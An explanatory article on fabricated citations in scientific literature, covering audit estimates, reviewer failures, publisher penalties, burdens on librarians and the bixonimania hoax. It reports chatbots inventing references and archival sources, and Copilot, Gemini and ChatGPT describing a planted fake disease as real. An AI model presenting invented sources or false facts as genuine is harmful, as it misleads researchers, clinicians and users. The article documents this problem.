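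Zhao and colleagues estimated the number of invented references from the share of titles that their software couldn't match. That share was fairly stable until late 2022, and they attributed the later increase to language models. For example, if 15 titles in 1,000 had no match before chatbots and 19 have none now, the method counts four as invented, but it doesn't identify which four. Anything else that made titles harder to match after 2022 would inflate the estimate. The total for 2025 assumes that the trend continued after August, when their data ended.

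The two biggest studies give very different figures for invented references in PubMed Central. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 8,140 appeared there in August 2025 alone, about twice as many as the Lancet audit found in three years. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares the studies, and their methods may explain the difference. The Lancet audit covered only references with a PubMed identifier and excluded the other 23%, according to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers*. A paper that doesn't exist has no identifier of its own, so many of the invented references were probably among those excluded.

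The Lancet audit is better evidence of the trend. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that it found an invented reference in one paper in 2,828 in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. About 91% of the references the software labelled as invented really were, but Practical Neurology notes that the validation didn't measure how many the software missed.

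Newer data from a small field also show a rise. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports 30 confirmed invented references in 14 papers on computing education, out of 464 candidates checked by hand. At SIGCSE TS, the one conference with complete data for both years, the number rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

### Why reviewers miss them

Most affected papers, including 91% of those in the Lancet audit, contain only one or two invented references among many real ones. The median paper in the ACL study had 39 references, so a reviewer who spent three minutes checking each would need almost two hours. Sakai and colleagues point out that reviewers often have to judge several papers on unfamiliar subjects in a short time, and that a late review can get a reviewer's own submission rejected.

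The false references also look real. Naddaf and Quill examine one that a model generated in an experiment, for a supposed 2022 article on single-session therapy in the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*. The first author does research that subject and has published with the two supposed coauthors. Volume 18 is plausible for 2022, and the DOI starts like others from the journal. A reviewer would have to look for the article to discover that it doesn't exist.

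Later checks also miss most invented references. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions, and estimate that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. They also estimate that 78.8% of invented references submitted to arXiv get past its moderators, who don't systematically check reference lists. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* mentions an editorial by a higher-education journal's editors in which at least nine of 31 references were nonexistent or had the wrong journal or authors.

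Editors see more invented references than appear in published papers. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, told *Nature* that she rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. Grounded AI's chief executive said its software flags roughly ten times as many references in submissions as in published work. His company sells the software, but Johnston's experience fits his account.

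### What an invented reference shows about a paper

After GPTZero's scan, the NeurIPS board said that incorrect references don't necessarily invalidate a paper's content. A post on a statistics blog hosted at Columbia University, *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), objected to the board's attitude and asked what one such reference implies about the quality of the rest.

An invented reference in a published paper shows that nobody checked it against the original source, and the claim it is cited for may have no support. But it doesn't prove that a model wrote the paper, because the authors may have copied the reference from another paper or imported it from a database that already contained the error. It also isn't direct evidence about the paper's experiments, and an invented survey cited in the introduction doesn't make a proof invalid.

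The Lancet audit found that 18 of the 30 references in a 2025 paper on a surgical technique were invented. It's hard to believe that whoever wrote such a paper had read the literature they claimed to summarise. The audit also found 15 invented references in 11 papers in one surgical journal. All 11 papers had the same two core authors, and their subjects ranged from gene editing to gut microbes. That pattern is consistent with a paper mill, a business that sells fraudulent or low-quality papers.

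An invented reference also does more harm in a review article, whose data are the studies it cites, than in the introduction to another paper, where it affects one sentence. In the Lancet audit, review articles had a 57% higher rate of invented references than other papers.

When a paper contains invented references, a model may also have chosen some of the real ones. Zhao and colleagues found that the real references in such papers favoured prominent authors more than the references in comparable papers did. A reader who finds one invented reference should therefore check whether the other sources support the claims they are cited for.

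### Misconduct or clerical error

Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of medical journals, argued in a commentary on the Lancet audit that journals should retract any paper with an invented reference. They reason that authors accept responsibility for everything in a paper when they put their names on it. They also think retractions would make other authors check their references more carefully.

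Mohammad Hosseini and David Resnik, who study research ethics, argue that invented references are misconduct when they serve as data. If a review draws its conclusions from studies that don't exist, they say, its authors have in effect fabricated data. When a reference only provides background, Resnik thinks the right response depends on its role in supporting the results.

Sakai and colleagues make the strongest case for leniency. They found nonexistent works listed in Google Scholar, so an author can pick up a false reference without using a chatbot. Reviewers also accepted the affected papers for their findings, not their bibliographies. The researchers therefore oppose penalties after publication and recommend giving authors checking software before they submit. Topaz also thinks that in many papers with one or two invented references, the references are honest mistakes, and that a correction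 is more proportionate than a retraction.

Intent is hard to establish from a reference list. Renee Hoch, head of publication ethics at the publisher PLOS, told Retraction Watch that misconduct has a specific definition involving intent, and that the author's institution has to decide whether a case meets it. A commenter on the same article replied that failing to confirm a source exists borders on recklessness.

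The term "clerical error" suits a wrong page number better than a citation to a source nobody opened. But automatic retraction would treat a paper with one false background reference the same as a paper with 18 false references out of 30, and would remove sound results from the literature. Hosseini and Resnik's approach makes more sense, provided that journals correct the minor cases publicly, as Hosseini insists they should even when the findings are unaffected.

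### Rules and penalties

Conferences have adopted the clearest penalties, while publishers mostly decide case by case. Each publisher's date in this table is when its staff described the practice, which may have begun earlier.

| Organisation | What it does about an invented reference | Date |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR | Rejects the submission once people have confirmed the invention | 2026 conference |
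| ACL | Desk-rejects the paper, and the authors must go through the normal resubmission process | 2026 conference |
| *Review of International Political Economy* | Rejects the paper and bars the authors from resubmitting it to the journal | April 2026 |
| Springer Nature | Withdraws the submission | April 2026 |
| Sage | May reject, or ask for a revision if the conclusions are unaffected and there is no sign of wider misconduct | April 2026 |
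| Taylor & Francis | Returns the paper to its author, and usually rejects it if more than a small share of references are affected | May 2026 |
| PLOS | Doesn't automatically treat it as misconduct | May 2026 |

Naddaf and Quill also report that GPTZero screened more than 700,000 references in submissions to the 2026 ICLR conference and flagged 9,000 for people to check. The program chairs told Nature that about 1,000 manuscripts contained flagged references, but declined to say how many they rejected.

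Preprint servers don't conduct peer review, but one of them, arXiv, has introduced initial sanctions for AI-related errors, according to The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines*. A penalty might encourage authors to check their reference lists, but it won't catch many invented references unless somebody does check them.

### The cost to libraries and archives

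Readers who come across an invented source often ask a librarian to find it. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which runs some of the world's most used research archives, has warned that ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and other models make up archival references. Vergano, in *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*, gives two examples that do not exist, the "Journal of International Relief" and the "International Humanitarian Digital Repository". In the warning, quoted by Futurism, the Red Cross explained that these systems "do not conduct research, verify sources, or cross-check information".

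The Library of Virginia estimates that ChatGPT generates 15% of the reference questions it receives by email. Only some of those questions contain invented references. Sarah Falls, who oversees the library's work with researchers, told Vergano that unique records cause the most trouble because it is much harder to prove that one doesn't exist. Unlike a published book, which should appear in many catalogues, a letter may be in only one box.

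Falls said that the library would ask researchers to vet their sources and disclose which ones came from AI. It would probably also limit the time its staff spend on verification. A limit would be reasonable, but it would hurt people looking for real, obscure sources, because a librarian who stops early can't tell a badly described letter from an imaginary one.

Students run into the same problem. A Fudan graduate student's AI searches returned papers that she later found were missing from CNKI, a Chinese academic database. Her account is one anecdote and doesn't show how often this happens in China, but wherever it happens, someone has to search for each paper before giving up on it.

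The Red Cross recommends using online catalogues or the references in published scholarship to find real sources. Catalogues are the better choice, because published papers now contain some of the same invented references.

### How a false name comes back

An invented reference can spread from a chatbot conversation into published research. Suppose an author pastes one into a paper and Google Scholar lists it as a cited work. Another author finds the entry, assumes it describes a real paper and cites it too. The entry now has two citations, which makes it look more trustworthy.

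Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar listing for "Distraction-based attack prompts", supposedly a 2024 ACL paper by Wei Chen, Arjun Kumar and Lin Yang. The conference had no such paper, and the researchers could find nothing with a similar title, yet more than one later paper cites it. They couldn't establish whether the reference came from a model or a person. In another case, a wrong arXiv number for a real paper had spread to hundreds of citations.

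Zhao and colleagues found the same thing on a larger scale. A growing share of the titles they couldn't trace to a publication already appeared in Google Scholar as references in other papers. Their count would leave out any invented title that had spread widely enough, because their software accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed consistent evidence that several papers had cited it.

In Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026), Topaz says that other papers have already cited some of the invented references his team found, and that some appear in systematic reviews that inform treatment. A doctor reading a guideline based on such a review would have no obvious reason to look up the original reference.

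Models can also pass on a false name. A model with a search tool may find the index entry or a paper that cites it. A model without one may have learned the name in pretraining, since developers often train models on the open-access papers that Zhao and colleagues examined. The researchers expect future models to learn the references that models invent today, but they didn't test whether any model has already done so.

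### The bixonimania experiment

Bixonimania is an illness that the medical researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström, who works at Sweden's University of Gothenburg, made up with her team. They put the name online to see where it would go. The illness supposedly gave people sore eyes and discoloured eyelids after too much time at a screen. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, the team planted two posts on the blogging site Medium and two papers on a preprint server in early 2024.

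Anyone who read the papers should have seen that they were fake. At least one stated that it was entirely made up. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser". The listed funders included the Galactic Triad and Lord of the Rings, and the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise.

By April 2024, chatbots were describing bixonimania as real. Microsoft's Copilot called it an intriguing and relatively rare condition, Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some questions named bixonimania, but others only described discoloured eyelids and blue light, and the chatbot introduced the name. These are individual examples and don't show how often this happened. The short delay suggests that at least some chatbots found the pages by searching, because retraining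 a model usually takes longer, but the experiment couldn't determine whether the answers came from search or training.

Three researchers at the Maharishi Markandeshwar Institute of Medical Sciences and Research in India also repeated the name, citing the preprints as legitimate sources in a paper in Cureus, a peer-reviewed journal. The journal retracted the paper after the hoax came to light, according to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*. The preprint server also removed both preprints. Bixonimania now has its own Wikipedia page.

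A reference to one of these preprints differs from one that a model invents because the preprint existed. It had a title, an author's name and a page on a server, so software that checks only whether a source exists would have passed it. The disease was false, and a careful reader could have discovered that from the paper itself. A reader can't do this with a reference that a model invented, because there is no paper to read. Once somebody cites the invented reference, though, the two are harder to tell apart, because a search for either one finds scholarly work that treats it as real.

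### How errors get corrected, and how often

Google Scholar alerted Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse, that the *International Dental Journal* had cited him, but he didn't recognise the reference. Its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the reference gave the journal as *Nature*, and the DOI didn't lead to his preprint. He reported it in January 2026 on PubPeer, a site for comments on published papers, and in March the journal corrected the reference to cite the preprint. One of the dental paper's authors said that a chatbot's suggestion had accidentally been included during drafting and hadn't affected the conclusions.

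That case was easy because there was a real preprint to cite instead. Otherwise, the authors have to find another source for the claim or withdraw it. Cabanac thinks the publisher should first issue an expression of concern, a notice warning readers of a possible problem, and then decide whether to correct or retract the paper. Springer Nature's research-integrity director told Nature that his company corrects a paper if the authors can document how the error arose and show that the rest is reliable. More often, he said, such references reflect broader problems with the content. ACL lets authors publish a corrected version of a conference paper that is in its online archive.

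Publishers have rarely done any of this. When the Lancet team finished its audit in February 2026, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the 2,810 affected papers, or all but about 45. They may not have known about most of the others, since the audit came out only in May. Over the past year, several publishers have retracted papers and books with invented references, according to Naddaf and Quill, but there is no reliable total. Topaz and his colleagues want the main research-integrity databases to give invented references their own category, which would make it possible to count the corrections.
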